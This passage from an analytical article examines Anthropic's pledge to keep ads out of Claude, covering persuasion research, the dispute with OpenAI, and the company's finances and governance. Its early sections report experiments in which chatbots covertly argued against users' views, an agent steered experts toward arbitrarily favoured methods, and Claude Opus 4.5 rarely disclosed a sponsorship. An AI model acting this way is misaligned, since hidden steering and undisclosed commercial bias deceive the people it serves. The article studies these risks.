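Amodei worries in his essay that a much more powerful assistant could shape a person's opinions over months or years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a milder version of this scenario with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

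That is reassuring about hidden political influence from today's chatbots, but much less so about advertising. The chatbot had to wait for an economic policy to come up, while a person asking which flight to book has already raised the subject and is ready to decide. Political opinions may also be harder to shift than a choice between two similar products. And an advertiser might pay for an effect as small as one extra buyer in every hundred.

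A clearly labelled sales agent inside ChatGPT could influence people more than a secret bias, though users would at least know who was paying. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. In the book experiment, the chatbot with labels and a warning sold more sponsored books than the one that hid its purpose.

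AI can also influence professional users. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices.

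No advertiser or flattery was involved, and the specialists didn't necessarily make mistakes, since both methods were reasonable. But the result weakens the idea that business customers' expert staff will catch a biased model. A coin flip set the agent's preference, and a supplier with something to sell could set it just as easily.

### Claude compared with its rivals

These studies don't settle whether Claude flatters people less than its rivals do. Sharma and colleagues studied only Claude, and Wu and colleagues measured favouritism towards sponsors, not flattery. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released newer models since those tests.

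Even on sponsorship, the results don't match how the companies make money. Google has a huge advertising business, but its Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive flight only 37% of the time, less often than GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released before it sold any ads. Training choices seem to matter more here than whether the developer sells advertising.

A lack of persuasive ability doesn't explain Claude's restraint with payday loans. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. But in the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models, including Claude. If Anthropic or one of its customers told Claude to sell, it would probably be good at it.

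### What removing advertising leaves in place

Keeping ads out of an assistant removes one cause of distorted answers, and the book experiment suggests this cause could become a large one. It also removes one reason to keep people talking. But a company without advertisers can still train its model on ratings that reward flattery, and Claude's users gave higher ratings to some of its riskier conversations. To address that, Anthropic would have to change what it rewards in training, for example by asking people a week later whether the advice had helped.

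## The pledge to keep advertising out of Claude

Anthropic's main promise in *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February 2026, is to keep ads out of conversations with Claude. The announcement came less than three weeks after OpenAI revealed its plans for ads in ChatGPT. Anthropic doesn't object to advertising elsewhere, and concedes at the start that it helps people discover products and pays for free services such as email. The company has run its own ad campaigns, and customers in the advertising industry use its models. MediaPost describes Anthropic as building software that brands and agencies will use in place of their traditional ways of working.

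### What Anthropic promised

Under the pledge, users won't see sponsored links beside their conversations. Advertisers won't influence Claude's answers, and Claude won't include third-party product placements that users didn't ask for. The ban on sponsored links also covers labelled, separate ads like those OpenAI puts under ChatGPT's answers.

The rule on placements covers only third parties, so Anthropic can still promote its own products. For example, Claude could suggest that a user move to a more expensive plan.

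The pledge also contains no promise about engagement or flattery. Anthropic cites the pursuit of engagement as a reason to refuse ads, but it doesn't rule out optimising for engagement for other reasons, such as keeping subscribers. OpenAI, which sells ads, said in January that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders would find this claim hard to check because they can't see what a company rewards in training, whereas anyone using Claude would notice a sponsored link.

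### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's first argument is that people often reveal more in a conversation with an assistant than they would in a search, which makes them easier to influence. Search engine users also expect to sort through a mix of ordinary and sponsored results. Anthropic says its own analysis found that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal, though it gives no figure. OpenAI's answer is to keep ads away from subjects such as health, but this works only when its software recognises the subject. That may be difficult when, for example, someone can't sleep and doesn't know whether they need a new mattress or are seriously ill.

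Anthropic then argues that advertising could have unpredictable effects on a model, because developers have a limited understanding of how the goals they set for a model shape its behaviour. It mentions early research suggesting that models can reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people. This is a good reason not to train an assistant to earn advertising revenue, but a weaker objection to ads that OpenAI promises to keep separate from the answers.

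The third reason is that advice can hide a commercial motive. Anthropic gives the example of a user who sleeps badly. An assistant without advertisers would explore causes such as stress and habits, while an ad-supported one would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic accepts that these aims are often compatible, but users can't easily tell when they conflict, because a recommendation looks the same whether or not an advertiser paid for it. The e-book experiment supports this point well, since most people who used the persuasive chatbot reported no bias.

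Anthropic argues that even ads kept out of Claude's answers would reward the company for getting people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, though the most useful conversation might be a short one. The point about return visits is stronger than the one about time now that many of ChatGPT's advertisers pay for clicks or purchases, but a company that sells subscriptions also wants people to return.

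Anthropic's last reason is that advertising tends to expand. Once a company has ads, it builds them into its revenue targets and product plans, and boundaries that used to be clear become less so. Anthropic names no examples, but OpenAI has since provided a partial one. Its ads spread from one country to more than 40 in under seven months, although that expansion doesn't break its promise to keep ads from influencing answers.

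The pledge depends heavily on this last argument. Anthropic concedes that more transparent ads, or ads that users choose to see, might avoid some of its concerns. It refuses them anyway because it expects any advertising business to grow. A reader who thinks a company can limit itself to opt-in ads has much less reason to accept a complete ban.

### Purchases and commissions

The pledge still allows Claude to help people buy things. Anthropic plans features for finding and comparing products, and is particularly interested in "agentic commerce", in which Claude handles a purchase or booking from start to finish. Anthropic requires that the user, never an advertiser, initiate any interaction with a third party.

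That rule covers who starts a purchase but not who pays Anthropic for it. Suppose a user asks Claude to book a hotel, and hotels pay Anthropic a 10% commission. The user requested the booking and saw no ads, yet Anthropic would earn $30 from a $300 room and only $15 from a $150 room, so it would have a reason to prefer the more expensive one.

The announcement doesn't mention commissions. Anthropic writes that Claude's only incentive today is to give a helpful answer and that the company would "like to preserve that", which is weaker than a promise. Commissions can't have been a significant business by mid-2026, because Rijo attributes the revenue in the S-1 to metered usage and subscriptions. Anthropic could remove the doubt by promising to take no money from sellers. A promise to disclose such payments would be harder to keep, because Claude Opus 4.5 almost never mentioned the sponsorship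 in the flight-booking experiment.

### Products that other companies build on Claude

The pledge probably doesn't cover products that other companies build on Claude. Anthropic says advertisers won't influence "Claude's responses", which could in principle include the answers Claude gives inside a travel company's booking assistant. But it makes the promise to "our users" and never mentions its customers' products. On this narrower and more natural reading, the travel company could tell Claude to favour airlines that pay the company without breaking the pledge. A rule in Anthropic's usage policy could cover more than the pledge does.

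This affects a large part of the business, since Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, puts the API unit at about 45% of Anthropic's revenue. Much of what developers build through the API, such as coding tools, offers few opportunities for sponsorship, but shopping and travel apps offer more.

### The dispute with OpenAI

The companies had begun arguing about ads two weeks before the pledge, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the first criticism, according to *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, an article by the reporter Alex Heath in the newsletter Sources. Hassabis found it interesting that OpenAI had turned to ads so early and suggested that it might need the revenue. The next day, Amodei said Anthropic didn't need to "monetize a billion free users" because of a "death race" with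 another large company.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, called Amodei's comments "elitist" and "undemocratic". He argued that somebody has to pay for the computing that gives people access to AI, and that critics who sell almost entirely to enterprises tend not to think about reaching everyone else. He also said he would happily discuss ads with "the biggest online advertising platform in the world", meaning Google. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, also defended ads as a way to widen access.

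Heath was sceptical of both sides. He pointed out that OpenAI was aggressively pursuing Anthropic's enterprise customers, so the two companies differed less than their executives implied. He also thought OpenAI's motive for making money from ChatGPT's free users was plainly financial, and called the talk of democratic virtue "a nice bit of spin".

Anthropic then made the argument in television advertisements for the Super Bowl on 8 February, the day before OpenAI began its test. In the advertisements, an actor playing an AI assistant gives someone personal advice, then stops to sell them a product. Altman called the campaign deceptive because OpenAI had promised not to put ads in ChatGPT's answers.

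Altman was right that the commercials misrepresented what OpenAI was about to launch. They work better as a warning about where advertising might lead, which is Anthropic's argument in the pledge, but few viewers would have distinguished that warning from a description of OpenAI's product. Their tone was also much less respectful than that of the announcement, in which Anthropic had said it respected that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions".

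### Whether ads widen access

Lehane's objection is more serious than the insults that came with it. Many people can't afford $20 a month for Claude Pro, and protecting Claude's users from advertisers doesn't help people who can't use it.

Anthropic answers that it can expand access in other ways. It says it has brought AI tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries, started national education pilots with several governments and given nonprofits a large discount. It also promises to keep investing in its smaller models, so that the free version of Claude stays close to the best available. It "may consider" cheaper subscriptions and regional prices where there is clear demand.

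These measures don't fully meet the objection. A teacher in a partner country may benefit, but a shop assistant who wants more free messages gets nothing from a discount for nonprofits. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the programmes reach. Regional pricing could matter much more, since a subscription that costs little in San Francisco can be a large expense in Lagos, but Anthropic committed only to considering it.

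Without ads, each additional free message costs Anthropic money and brings in nothing unless the user later subscribes or persuades an employer to. Ads give a company some income from people who will never pay. OpenAI gives free users fewer messages if they switch ads off, and its Go plan, which includes ads, costs less than half as much as Claude Pro.

So far, ads bring in about $2 per user per year, which covers very little of the cost of ChatGPT's free service. Subscribers, enterprise customers and investors cover most of it. Advertisers also tend to pay less to reach people with little money to spend, so ads raise the least where subscriptions are hardest to afford.

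The same figure gives a rough estimate of the pledge's cost to Anthropic. If Claude had 100 million free users and ads could earn $2 a year from each, Anthropic would be giving up $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter pace. It could cover that much spending on free access with what its business customers pay. At the $36 per user implied by OpenAI's projections for 2030, the cost would rise to $3.6 billion a year, and both the access argument and the temptation to drop the pledge would be much stronger.

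Claude's audience has also grown without ads. In June the Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott dismissed Claude as a consumer product, but by September Rijo had reported a 540% rise in visits, using figures from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. The share of new users still using the site after six months had risen from 25% to 45%. These numbers make Elliott's verdict look too harsh, but they don't measure how many new users could never have paid, the group Lehane's argument is about.

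### The bills Anthropic has to pay

The S-1 contains no sign that Anthropic plans to sell ads. Rijo found no ad-supported tier or sponsored answers in it. The doubts about whether the pledge will last come from the company's costs.

Anthropic reported in its original filing that it owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. An amended filing on 2 November raised the minimum to $276.2 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google is due $121.3 billion of this, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. If Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it agreed to, it must pay the difference.

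These three contracts are less than a third of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's spending commitments are due before the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year. Anthropic also had an operating loss of more than half a billion dollars in the third quarter, after a small profit the previous quarter.

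Anthropic's income is less certain than its bills. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that the company's customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would squeeze its margins. A company in that position looks for new sources of revenue, and Claude's free users would be an obvious one.

Ads on today's scale would cover little of what Anthropic has committed to pay. OpenAI's annualized ad revenue in November was roughly 2% of Anthropic's yearly commitments. Anthropic would be breaking a promise it has advertised on national television to cover a small share of its costs. The case for ads would be stronger if OpenAI came anywhere near the $100 billion in annual ad revenue it has projected for 2030.

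Phillips expects Anthropic to hold roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the share sale, enough to cover nearly two years of the average bill even with no revenue.

### New shareholders and the founders' control

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November. The company sold them at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They opened at $111.50, and Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion before the price fell to around $95 that afternoon. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Investors who pay these prices expect large profits eventually.

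Outside investors can't vote the pledge away, however. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Strategic business partners, presumably including Google and Amazon, mostly hold shares without votes. Either company might in any case prefer that Anthropic not compete for advertisers' money.

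None of these arrangements commits Anthropic to keeping ads out. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A future board could argue, much as Lehane did at Davos, that ads would serve this purpose by paying for free access, and the trustees could accept that argument in good faith.

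For now, it is mainly the founders who decide whether to keep the pledge. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that they will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left. The pledge therefore depends on the founders continuing to believe in it, and later on what the trustees think benefits humanity.

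The founders can ignore a shareholder vote more easily than a falling share price. According to Rijo, Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion for about 5,300 staff in the first half of 2026, or more than $400,000 each. If the shares fell for long, Anthropic would find it harder to keep its researchers and raise money for computing, and employees would have their own reasons to want new revenue.

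The share sale hasn't changed Anthropic's position so far. In late November, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* (2026) reported that the company still ruled out ads in Claude, even as advertisers grew more interested in its users. The trade publication said the listing and Anthropic's financial commitments could test that refusal.

In the original announcement, Anthropic says that if it needs to revisit its no-ads approach, it will be transparent about its reasons. The pledge has no minimum period, and no outside body has to approve a change. Anthropic could therefore introduce ads next year without breaking the pledge, provided it explained why.
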